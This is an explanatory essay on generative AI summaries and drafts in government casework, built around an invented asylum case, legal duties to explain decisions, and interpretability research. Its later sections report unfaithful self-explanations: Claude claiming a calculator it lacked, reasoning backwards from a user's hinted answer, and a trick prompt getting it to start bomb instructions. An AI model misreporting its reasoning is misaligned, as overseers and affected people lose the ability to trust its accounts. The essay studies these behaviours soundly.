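# Human oversight as a safeguard when governments cannot explain how generative AI produced its content

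## How generative models enter government decisions

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Public bodies use it mostly for text, to summarise case files, answer questions about the rules, and draft letters and decisions. Some of that work feeds into administrative decisions, which a public body makes about a particular person or organisation, such as a visa refusal or a benefit award. Those affected often have a right to be told the reasons for a decision, which they can then contest. But nobody can fully show how a generative model arrived at a given sentence. Agencies have mostly responded by promising that a competent person will check the output before anyone acts on it.

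Government use of generative AI is growing, though the figures are rough. The Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that 11 US federal agencies listed a total of 282 generative AI uses in their official inventories in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. An entry may be a small pilot or a tool used across an agency, so the count is a poor measure of how much staff use the technology. Staff surveys are a better measure of daily use, but they tend to ask about AI in general. In Ireland, almost half of senior civil servants in a union survey said they use AI at least weekly, according to The Irish Times' *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants ‘increasingly common’* (2026). About half of the union's 4,500 members took part.

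Casework seems to lag behind policy work in its use of AI. In the UK civil service's 2025 staff survey, 57% of respondents at the science and technology department said AI saves them at least an hour a week, against around 22% at the tax and benefits departments, which decide large numbers of individual cases. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* attributes the gap to access to tools, digital skills and the nature of the work. Official counts miss some use. *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre based on 31 interviews in eight administrations, found that civil servants often experiment with commercial tools outside official channels.

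### What the software does

Nearly all the systems at issue here are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, which a developer adjusts by training the model on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next in a passage.

The UK government's *AI Insights*, a series of technical notes for public bodies, describes how a generative language model works. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers that partly captures the token's meaning, and adds a code for its position to preserve word order. Many layers of arithmetic then adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens around it. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the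 text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* describes the text a generative model produces as "statistically likely in response to a prompt". Developers improve the output with further training, partly from human feedback. But the model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and they read equally well. A statement in the output that the source material does not support is called a fabrication or, more commonly, a hallucination.

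The prompt is everything that goes into the model. In the simplest case, it is the question somebody types. A working government system also adds earlier exchanges, documents, and a "system prompt", which is a set of standing instructions from whoever built the tool. The official using the tool may never see those instructions. If the builder has asked for no more than one page, or for a focus on why the applicant left her country, that affects which details the model leaves out.

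A model on its own has only what it absorbed in training, which won't include last month's policy change or anybody's case file. For a single file the fix is simple enough, since the software can put the whole document into the prompt if it fits. For a large library of guidance, builders use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search followed by a piece of writing. *AI Insights* sets out the steps:

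1. The software slices the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into numbers that reflect its meaning, and stores them in a database.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the chunks whose numbers lie closest.
3. It adds those chunks to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

An answer can therefore go wrong in two places. The search may retrieve the wrong passages, or miss an exception that appears a few pages after the rule. The model may then write something that the passages don't support. *AI Insights* says in its note on these systems that a model with incomplete or contradictory sources may still fabricate details to produce a coherent response. In newer "agentic" versions, the software checks its own draft for gaps, searches again and redrafts, which gives the official more steps to account for.

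### Summaries, policy answers and drafts

An officer may use a generative model to summarise an interview transcript or a bundle of medical letters without asking for a recommendation. The Government of Canada lists summaries of client information among its higher-risk uses and applies its Directive on Automated Decision-Making to them, as it does to systems that determine eligibility. Its reason is that a summary can affect how an officer views a case. That seems right, because an officer who works from the summary can weigh only the facts it includes.

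A tool that answers questions about policy sits a little closer to the decision, because it supplies the rule that the officer will apply. HM Treasury's *HERMeS (HMT's Excerpt Retrieval Messaging System)* is a chatbot that answers staff questions from the finance ministry's internal documents. It mostly affects how long staff spend looking for information. The stakes are higher when the same design covers immigration rules or benefit regulations, because one bad answer can affect every case in which a caseworker asks the same question. New York City's public-facing MyCity chatbot, launched to help business owners with local rules, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to a lack of testing on the specific subject, as the city relied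 on the model's general competence.

Drafting is the use closest to the decision. The model proposes a classification ("credible", "refuse", "urgent") or writes the reasons for the decision, and its text can end up in the applicant's letter with little or no editing. In a milder example, the OECD reports that the Canada Revenue Agency has a tool that helps employees in its service-feedback programme review cases and prepare correspondence.

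Governments automated parts of their casework long before generative AI. Florida's ACCESS platform for public benefits runs on rules that people wrote in code. When systems like it fail, the usual cause is a miscoded rule, which a patient auditor can find. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, gives families a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that combines facts about the family, each with a weight learned from past records, and an auditor can read the weights. Other risk scores, including some that predate language models, come from models too complex to inspect in that way.

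The form of the output is a bigger change for whoever has to check it. A score of 17 is a single claim. It may sway the caseworker, but she still has to find the facts and write the reasons herself. A page of prose may contain thirty claims, each of which could be right or wrong, and reflects an unstated choice about what to leave out. Unlike a score, it also already looks like a set of reasons. Rystrøm and colleagues criticize existing taxonomies for grouping the two together, since a "suggesting" system could produce either one risk score or several paragraphs, and they warn that fluent explanations can seem authoritative without reflecting the basis of the output. Generative models may also be less consistent than coded rules, which always give the same result for the same facts. The Government of Canada asks institutions to consider whether variation between outputs from similar prompts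 could lead to unequal treatment.

### An invented asylum case

The following case is invented and uses no details from real files, but the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, does have AI tools for asylum caseworkers.

A woman claims asylum. An officer interviews her for most of a day, and the transcript runs to 50 pages. On page 9, she describes how police held her for two nights after a demonstration. On page 31, in the middle of an answer about her job, she mentions that they detained her again the next spring, for a week. On page 38, she says a man from the same police station later threatened her brother.

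A language model turns the transcript into a one-page summary that is clear, well organised and mostly correct. But the summary states that police detained her once, which is a fabrication, and leaves out the threat to her brother, which is an omission (a relevant fact in the source that is missing from the output). Both errors bear on the caseworker's decision about whether the woman would be in danger if she went back.

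An error in one tool's output can carry over into the next. Suppose the caseworker, relying on the mistaken summary, asks the policy tool how the guidance treats people whom the police detained once and then released. The search finds passages on that subject, and the answer may be accurate even though the question was wrong. A drafting tool then writes a refusal letter from the summary and the policy answer. The agreement between the three texts is reassuring, but it arises because the mistake in the summary has passed into the other two.

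| Person | Has read or heard before the decision | Has probably not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing officer | The whole interview | The summary, unless she also decides the case |
| Caseworker who decides | The summary, the policy answer, the draft letter | The tool's standing instructions, and any transcript page she does not open |
| Senior colleague who signs off | The draft letter, perhaps the summary | The transcript |
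| Claimant | Her own interview | The summary, the policy answer and the draft letter |

The claimant is best placed to spot both errors, but she gets the letter only after the decision is final and may never learn that a summary existed.

### The tool assists, a person decides

Governments describe the safeguard in similar terms. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* favours tightly limited internal uses, "with accountable public servants making final decisions". Australia's finance department tells its staff that AI should support human judgement without replacing it, and that they must verify outputs and remain accountable, according to a notice from the records-management body RIMPA, *Australian Department of Finance Releases New Guidance on the Responsible Use* (2026). This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person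 must act on the output or approve it before it takes effect.

*Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, published by the New Zealand government on Digital.govt.nz, gives the example of an official who uses generative AI to shorten a long public document for a website. Before publishing the summary, she asks a colleague to review it and makes sure that it is accurate and culturally appropriate and that no key context is missing. Accuracy and missing context are the right things to check in the asylum summary too. But the caseworker has to read the 50 pages to confirm that the one-page summary is accurate and complete, and the agency presumably bought the tool in large part to save her that reading.

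The formula also assumes that reviewers have the training, time and standing to disagree. In the Irish union survey that The Irish Times reported, 68% of the senior staff who use AI felt inadequately trained for it, and 49% of respondents said their workplace lacked sufficiently clear guidelines. The Government of Canada also acknowledges the problem of workload, and warns that teams may over time start treating rankings or summaries as decisions, even where the designers meant the tool only as support.

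It is unclear what the human reviewer is supposed to explain. If the claimant's lawyer asks why the letter mentions one detention, the caseworker can explain why she refused the claim and admit that she relied on a summary, but she cannot say why the model wrote "once". The Government of Canada accepts that such opacity can undermine procedural fairness when an institution owes someone reasons, for instance when it denies a benefit. Agencies that promise human review rarely say whether the reviewer must account for only the decision or also for how the text she reviewed was produced.

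A caseworker who reads as far as page 31 has a fair chance of catching the wrong number of detentions, because that page contradicts it. The omission of the threat to the brother is harder to catch, because the summary contains no sentence about him for her to doubt.

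## Four meanings of explaining how content was produced

Suppose the lawyer asks the agency to explain how it came to state that police detained her client once. The agency could answer in four quite different ways:

1. Mechanism: what in the model caused it to write "once".
2. Source: which passage of the transcript supports the statement.
3. Process: which tool, model version, prompt and people had a part in the summary and the letter.
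4. Reasons: why the refusal is justified in law and on the facts.

People who disagree about whether generative AI is explainable often have different meanings from this list in mind, so both sides can be right. An engineer who says that nobody can explain a model's output means mechanism, while a minister who promises an explanation for every refusal probably means reasons.

### The asylum summary, explained four ways

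Explaining the mechanism means identifying what caused the output. In one sense this is possible, because whoever runs the model could in principle record every calculation that led to the word "once". But that record would be an enormous table of numbers, and the lawyer wants an explanation she can understand. The instruction to keep to one page may have led the model to merge two similar events, or the second detention may have had little effect on the output because it came up in an answer about the woman's job. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody at the agency can tell whether either is true.

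Even a true account of how the error arose would leave important questions open. If a laboratory traced the error to the one-page limit, the agency could change the instruction, which would greatly help later claimants. But the lawyer could not learn from that finding how many times police detained her client, whether the caseworker opened the transcript, or whether a second detention should change the result.

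Source is easier to establish, since a person can do it by reading. Page 9 supports the statement that police held the woman after a demonstration, but nothing supports the word "once", and page 31 contradicts it. A tool that adds page references might well cite page 9 for the whole sentence, and a hurried reader would find a detention there and move on. Page references also don't help a reader notice that the summary leaves out the threat to the brother. A person can establish source even when every other kind of explanation is missing. For example, a caseworker who finds unsigned notes in an old file can check every line against the transcript and show that the notes are accurate without knowing who or what wrote them.

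Explaining the process depends on keeping records. The agency might be able to show that the tool ran on a Tuesday morning, on the complete transcript, with a known model version and known instructions, and that the caseworker changed nothing before she sent the draft letter to her senior colleague. The summary could still be wrong. The records would still help the lawyer, who might learn from them that nobody opened page 31.

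The letter gives the reasons. Refugee law protects people who have a well-founded fear of persecution. Police held this claimant once, for two nights, and let her go, which suggests that they had no lasting interest in her, so the risk to her on return is low. That would be a respectable argument if nothing else had happened to her. A reader who judges only the reasoning will find little wrong with it, and will not learn that it rests on a model-written summary that the transcript contradicts.

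### Legal duties to explain

Canada's federal rules, which cover AI summaries of client information, fit the invented case well. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies them even where an officer makes the final decision. The rules cover a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that only directs clients to government websites.

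The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to give affected people "a meaningful explanation" of "how and why the decision was made". A department can publish a general explanation of common results for systems with little impact, but for more consequential systems it must explain to the client, in plain language, any decision that denies a benefit or service.

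To explain "why" is to give reasons. "How" is less clear. It could mean the mechanism, but no plain-language letter could contain a language model's arithmetic, so it more naturally means the process, that is, what part the system played and what information it used. Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2023), from an official review of the Directive, had already listed the lack of criteria for a meaningful explanation among the problems to fix. The government proposed further changes to the wording in November 2024.

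When a department licenses a proprietary system, the Directive requires the government to keep the right to access and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case. This access is for auditors rather than clients. An auditor could run tests on a language model, which might show when the tool leaves out a second detention but not why.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with the question more directly in a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the credit agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. An expert appointed by a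 Vienna court advised that CK should receive the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor, and the court then asked the CJEU what that phrase requires.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK, whose credit had been profiled, could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this, in the court's view, because neither is concise or intelligible. But the court held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. It suggested that in a case like hers, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

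One passage of the judgment refers to a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved". It does not mean mechanism in the sense used here, because the paragraphs that follow reject both the formula and the step-by-step account. The word "actually" is important because it requires an explanation to be true of the calculation that produced the result, rather than a plausible story about how such scores usually work. The credit agency had told CK that it gave certain data equal weighting. The Court said that if the real profiling worked differently, the agency must explain the real profiling.

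A credit agency can do this because its formula has factors and weights. It is much less obvious what the "principles" behind a generated sentence would be. A government agency could change one detail in the transcript, run the tool again and report whether the summary changes. This would reveal something about causes without requiring anyone to examine the model's internal workings. The Court suggested something similar for credit profiles, but its judgment does not deal with generated text.

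The ruling also limits how far agencies that use commercial models could cite trade secrecy as an excuse for not explaining them. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule.

This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and in the asylum case a caseworker decides. But *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the CJEU held in a 2023 case, *SCHUFA*, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A lawyer in an EU country could try the same argument about a summary that the caseworker never checked, but it would be harder to make because a summary need not point to any particular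 outcome.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, avoids this difficulty by covering decisions in which people take part. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, summarises it as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements", which amounts to process and reasons. The agency that uses the system must give the explanation, while the developer only has to supply the information the agency needs to do so.

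The right is limited to "high-risk" systems, mostly those used in fields that the Act lists in Annex III. These include migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. An asylum tool would seem to qualify, but the Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and a developer could claim that exemption for a tool that only summarises.

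It is also unclear when people can start using the right. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union published an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus. For the fields in Annex III, it postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the main duties attached to those systems, to 2 December 2027. It did not change Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. By its text, Article 86 therefore already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an asylum tool high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An agency that receives a request before then has a good argument that it need not answer, although the Omnibus does not settle the point.

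Claimants may have to wait longer when a government already uses the tool. If an agency puts a high-risk system into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the Omnibus gives the agency and the developer until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The remaining duty, to give reasons for a decision, is much older than the software. In common-law countries, where judges develop part of the law through their rulings, courts can require a public body to give reasons as a matter of fairness. The House of Lords accepted in *Doody* (1993), a case about prisoners serving life sentences, that English law has no general duty to give reasons. But fairness or legislation requires them for many decisions, including asylum refusals. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords held that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so readers can see why the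 authority decided the main disputed issues as it did. Canada's Supreme Court recognised a duty to give reasons in some circumstances in *Baker* (1999), an immigration case. The refusal letter could meet the standard without mentioning a model if it dealt properly with the issues in dispute.

| Duty | Key words | What it requires | Does it cover a caseworker who relies on an AI summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
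| Canada's Directive (2023 text) | "how and why the decision was made" | Process and reasons | Yes |
| EU data protection law, as the CJEU reads it | "procedure and principles actually applied" | Process, and a true account of the criteria | Only if the decision counts as fully automated |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | "main elements" | Process and reasons | Yes, if the tool is high-risk |
| Common-law duty | Intelligible and adequate reasons | Reasons | Yes, where the duty arises |

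None of these duties requires an account of the computation inside a model. The CJEU comes closest, because it requires organisations to explain truthfully how personal data led to a result, but they can do this without describing that computation.

More surprisingly, none of them plainly requires an explanation of source, even though a comparison with the transcript would expose the mistake about the detentions. The CJEU does say that people must be able to understand which of their data was used in an automated decision, but "your interview transcript" would be an accurate answer that didn't help the claimant.

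EU data protection law offers a partial way around this. People can ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct, whether or not a machine made the decision. The CJEU applied that right to CK's credit profile, even though a company had generated the profile itself. By the same logic, a claimant in an EU country could ask for the summary of her interview, subject to any exceptions. She would quickly see the word "once" and might notice that the summary left out her brother.

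### The argument from human opacity

The law may leave mechanism out because it has never been able to get mechanism from people. Nobody can trace the events in a caseworker's brain that led her to refuse a claim, and the legal system manages without. Some lawyers conclude that it should manage without mechanism for generative AI too. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by lawyers at a US firm, sets out a version of this argument. It concerns mortgages and job applications rather than government casework, but the logic carries over. In steps, the last of which Debevoise leaves mostly implicit, it goes like this:

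1. People need explanations of decisions so that they can correct errors, appeal, or make a better application next time.
2. Human decision-makers cannot say exactly which factors influenced them, or how much each one weighed.
3. The law accepts this, and asks them only for the main factors in the decision.
4. Organisations can already explain most decisions made with generative AI to the same standard.
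5. It would be inconsistent to demand more of the software than of a person.

The law firm Debevoise gives the example of a loan officer who turns down a mortgage. She may not know whether her general view of the economy affected her, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side business would last. US credit law requires the lender to give specific reasons for the refusal, but not a full account of every factor and its weight. Debevoise adds that a law firm's hiring committee can likewise explain why it liked a candidate, but not how much her body language mattered compared with her grades.

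Most psychologists would agree that self-knowledge is limited. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked them why, none mentioned its position. Similarly, an official who disliked a claimant's manner may sincerely write that her account lacked detail.

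The weak step is the claim that organisations can explain AI decisions to the same standard. Debevoise uses the term "rationale explainability" for an account of the factors that weighed most heavily in a decision. A lender that says a low credit score led to a refusal is both justifying the decision and making a claim about its cause. Someone can check that claim if the lender used a conventional scoring formula. But Debevoise says that a language model's explanation of why it gave a particular output "almost certainly won't be accurate", and experiments on models' accounts of themselves support that doubt. Debevoise then asks readers to suppose that a résumé-screening tool could identify the two factors that weighed most in its score, although whether a language model can do that reliably is the point in dispute.

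Debevoise also compares the model to the immune system. Someone who falls ill after a party can say that she was run down and caught a virus there. A doctor can treat her on that basis, although nobody could trace every cell and molecule involved. This is a good defence of rough explanations, but they are useful only if they are true. The explanation "the model merged two similar events" is equally simple, but the agency has no comparable grounds for believing it.

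A defender of the argument could reply that the explanation need not come from the model. The caseworker made the decision, so she can give the main factors behind it, as officials always have. This is a strong reply when only the decision itself needs explaining. It also shows that what is special about an official has little to do with how well she understands her own reasoning.

A lawyer or a judge can ask the caseworker whether she read page 31, and she will usually know. She has a duty to consider the evidence, and her employer can discipline her if she doesn't. The reasons she wrote at the time also limit what she can say later. In *Ermakov* (1996), a housing case, the English Court of Appeal was unwilling to let an authority replace its original reasons after a challenge. If she tells one claimant that a single short detention shows no lasting police interest, the lawyer for a later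 claimant who was detained three times can ask why that does not show the opposite.

Anyone can also question the model, but it generates its answer the same way it generated the summary, normally from only the text of the earlier exchange. It has no duties, and it may answer the same question differently tomorrow.

None of this prevents the caseworker from rationalising, and questioning may even encourage it by giving her a position to defend. Her stated reasons are still useful because the lawyer can test them against the file, even if they aren't what led to her decision. If she says that police had no lasting interest in the claimant, the lawyer can refute this by pointing to the week in detention the following spring.

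The same test works on reasons that a model drafted and the caseworker adopted. The argument from human opacity succeeds to that extent, because whether a ground for refusal is lawful does not depend on who or what wrote it, or on whether anyone can trace the computation behind its wording.

It is less convincing for summaries. Senior officials have always relied on notes written by others, and they can't see into a clerk's mind either. But the caseworker can ask a clerk whether he read to the end of the transcript, what he thought she needed to know, and whether he left out anything about the family. He may misremember or cover up a mistake, but his answers are evidence because he did the work and remembers some of it. If a model wrote the summary, she has to go back to the transcript to find out.

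Agencies can also test a model in ways they can't test a clerk. They can run the same transcript fifty times, or move the second detention to page 10 and see whether it then appears in the summary. "The same standard" is therefore a poor way to frame the issue, since people and models call for different checks. A badly worded standing instruction also affects every file the tool summarises, while a careless clerk affects only the files he handles. That is a reason to test the tool more heavily than a clerk, but not a reason to demand the mechanism behind each sentence.

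## Why neither the model's computation nor its own account explains the text

An agency that wanted to explain how the model produced the word "once" could study the computation behind it or ask the model. But so far, researchers can interpret only small parts of such a computation, and a model's account of its own output is often incomplete and sometimes plainly wrong.

### How the model arrives at a word

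Suppose the model has written "Police detained her" and the next token is due. The last layer gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more, but assume that only three have a realistic chance here: "once" with a score of 2, "twice" with 1 and "repeatedly" with 0. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ [sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens]

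The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, so every result is positive. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that determines how strongly the program favours high scores. The tool's builder usually chooses the temperature, although some vendors fix it for some models.

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the three scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and 7.39 is 67% of that. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before it takes the exponentials, which widens the gaps between them. (The last column below adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

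| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "once" | 2 | 67% | 87% |
| "twice" | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| "repeatedly" | 0 | 9% | 2% |

The program then draws one token at random, using these probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it takes the token with the highest score. Builders often choose a low temperature for factual work because the output varies less. In this example, a low temperature makes the mistake more common, because the wrong word has the highest score. At a temperature of 1, the same model with the same transcript would write the correct "twice" in about a quarter of runs. So part of the true answer to the lawyer's question is that the program happened to draw the wrong word.

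A model can continue the same text in quite different ways. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that researchers had deliberately trained to add irrelevant advice to its answers. They had the model continue an answer listing top law schools 50 times at a temperature of 1. It told the reader to call the emergency number 9-1-1 in 42% of the continuations and encouraged the reader to vote in 56%.

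Each token the program draws becomes part of the input for the next one. If it draws "once", "for two nights" becomes likely to follow and "and again the next spring" becomes unlikely, so a single draw can determine the rest of the sentence. Lindsey and colleagues saw a strong form of this when a trick prompt got Claude to begin instructions for making a bomb. Partway through the sentence, the constraints of grammar and consistency almost always kept the model listing ingredients until the clause or sentence ended, and it refused at the start of the next sentence.

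Small uncertainties also add up over a page. If the most likely token has a 99% probability at every step of a 500-token summary, the chance that the program picks it every time is less than 1% (0.99^500). Most of the other possible summaries would differ only in wording, but some might differ on a fact. The agency files one of these summaries and may be unable to produce it again, particularly after the vendor has retired the model.

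A model's computation can represent words it will produce well after the next one. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. When a model summarises a transcript, its computation may likewise represent a single detention well before it reaches the word "once", in which case the error began before that word was drawn.

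### Why a full record is still not an explanation

A full record of the scores, the draws and the arithmetic behind them would completely describe how the model produced the summary. An engineer could replay it and get the same text, but the lawyer could not learn from it why the summary mentions one detention.

One obstacle is the size of the computation. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token it reads or writes. A 50-page transcript has perhaps 30,000 tokens, so a record of the computation behind one summary of it would have several quadrillion entries.

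Even a reader with unlimited time could not explain the text from the numbers in the model's computation, because the numbers have no labels. An auditor can read a benefits rule that people wrote in code, but nobody wrote a language model's weights, and even the developers have to work out afterwards what the weights do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post about the company's research for a wider public, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Individual units in the model also tend to have several unrelated functions, so a large number in one of them doesn't identify a particular idea.

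The lawyer also wants to know why the model wrote "once" when page 31 should have led it to write "twice". A good answer would identify the few things that made the difference and tell her something about other cases, for example that the tool tends to miss events mentioned in answers about something else. The record covers only this one run, and it does not show whether the detention on page 31 mattered more than a comma on page 12.

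Whatever caused the word must be somewhere in the record, so someone could object that the explanation is only hard to find. Interpretability researchers start from the same idea and try to turn the numbers inside a model into something a person can follow.

### What researchers can trace

Some of the most detailed work of this kind uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the route from a prompt to a single output token. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a companion to the paper by Lindsey and colleagues, sets out the method. In outline:

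1. Researchers train a "replacement model" to imitate part of the original in a more readable form. It consists of features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "it". The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.
2. They run one prompt and calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others, and how much it contributes to the next token.
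3. They discard the weaker connections, then group and label the remaining features by hand.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Step 4 is important because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the original. In one example, Claude completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

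A medical example is closer to an official's work. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. According to the graph, this answer depended on features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem instead.

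An agency would welcome an explanation like this for a refusal, because it identifies the idea that produced the answer and an experiment supports it. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as simple, with textbook symptoms, and warn against trusting a model's medical answers on the basis of it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

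The method handles neither kind of mistake in the asylum summary well. To write "twice", the model has to combine what the woman said on pages 9 and 31. It does this through attention, the part of the model that moves information between positions in the text. The 2025 graphs treated the attention patterns as fixed, so they could show that information from page 9 reached the output but not why the model attended to that page and neglected page 31. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to trace where attention patterns come from. Without that information, the original graphs were useless for many prompts.

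The missing threat to the brother is even harder to explain. A graph shows which features were active, but an omission may come from something that stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem with the bomb instructions. They could trace what led the model to begin writing, but the graph did not show why nothing had triggered a refusal sooner. They call this a general shortcoming of the method.

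The length of a case file is a further barrier. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that understanding the graphs takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, and that Anthropic would have to improve the method to reach thousands of words. The woman's transcript has about 25,000. Each graph also explains only one token. At two hours per token, a 500-token summary would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, even if the longer prompt added no time. In practice, an investigator would trace only the disputed word, but someone would first have to notice that "once" is wrong, probably by reading page 31.

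### What a government customer can inspect

All of this research depends on access to the model's internals. A government that uses a closed model, whose weights the developer does not release, can save its prompts and the text it gets back. It may also know the temperature, and some vendors will return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step. Those probabilities would show that "twice" was a close second, but not why. The government cannot draw an attribution graph, because the vendor keeps the weights and internal values.

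A contract can give auditors more access, as Canada's rules require. But to trace how a model produced a sentence, the auditors would need the weights of the exact version that wrote it, a replacement model trained for that version, and specialists to interpret the results. An agency could run an open-weight model, whose developers publish the weights, and record every number it computes, but it would still need the replacement model and the specialists.

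Another approach is to trace an output to the training data. Ideally, researchers would retrain the model without a particular document and see whether the output changed, but training is too expensive to repeat for every document. They instead estimate the effect with statistical methods such as influence functions, which Anthropic has applied to models with up to 52 billion weights. Outsiders can rarely do this because most developers do not publish their training data.

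Even a perfect method of tracing output to training data would help little with the asylum summary, because the facts about the woman came from the prompt and no training document records how often police detained her. The analysis might show that the model had learned from thousands of news reports to follow "Police detained her" with "once", but the caseworker could still check the claim fastest by reading the transcript. Training data matters more when a policy tool answers from what the model learned in training instead of from the documents it retrieved. Tracing could then help show that a wrong answer about benefits reflects an old rule or another country's.

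### Asking the model why

A caseworker cannot use the model's computation to explain the text, but can ask the model, "Why did you write that police detained her once?" and get a fluent reply in seconds. That reply is also generated text. Training rewards the model for producing the kind of explanation that people give, but does not ensure that the explanation matches the earlier computation.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's computation with its own account in a small case. They asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. According to the graph, one route through the model estimated the total at around 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. That method would have worked,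 but the graph showed no sign that Claude had used it.

This mismatch arises because Claude learned to describe addition from text in which people describe it, but learned to do addition separately, as training strengthened whatever calculation gave correct predictions. A caseworker who asks about the word "once" might similarly get the answer that the second detention seemed less relevant, because a person who had left it out would say something like that.

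Many newer models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is a more plausible explanation of the answer than one written afterwards, because each new token depends on the text so far. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it may not. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps correspond to what led to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced both kinds. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem, the graph confirmed that it used the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. In a third version, the prompt included an answer that the user had supposedly worked out by hand. Claude worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate figure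 that would lead to it, and presented the steps as an ordinary calculation.

Drafting tools encourage that kind of backward reasoning. If a caseworker has already decided to refuse and then asks a model for grounds, the grounds may be good, but they cannot be what led to the decision. The ChatGPT rationales in a dispute over US grant terminations raise the same problem.

### Tests with planted hints

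Most models are too large or too closed for anyone to trace a chain of thought in this way, so researchers test it from the outside. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the approach. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that pushed the models towards a particular answer, such as an opinion from a supposed authority or a set of examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the added features.

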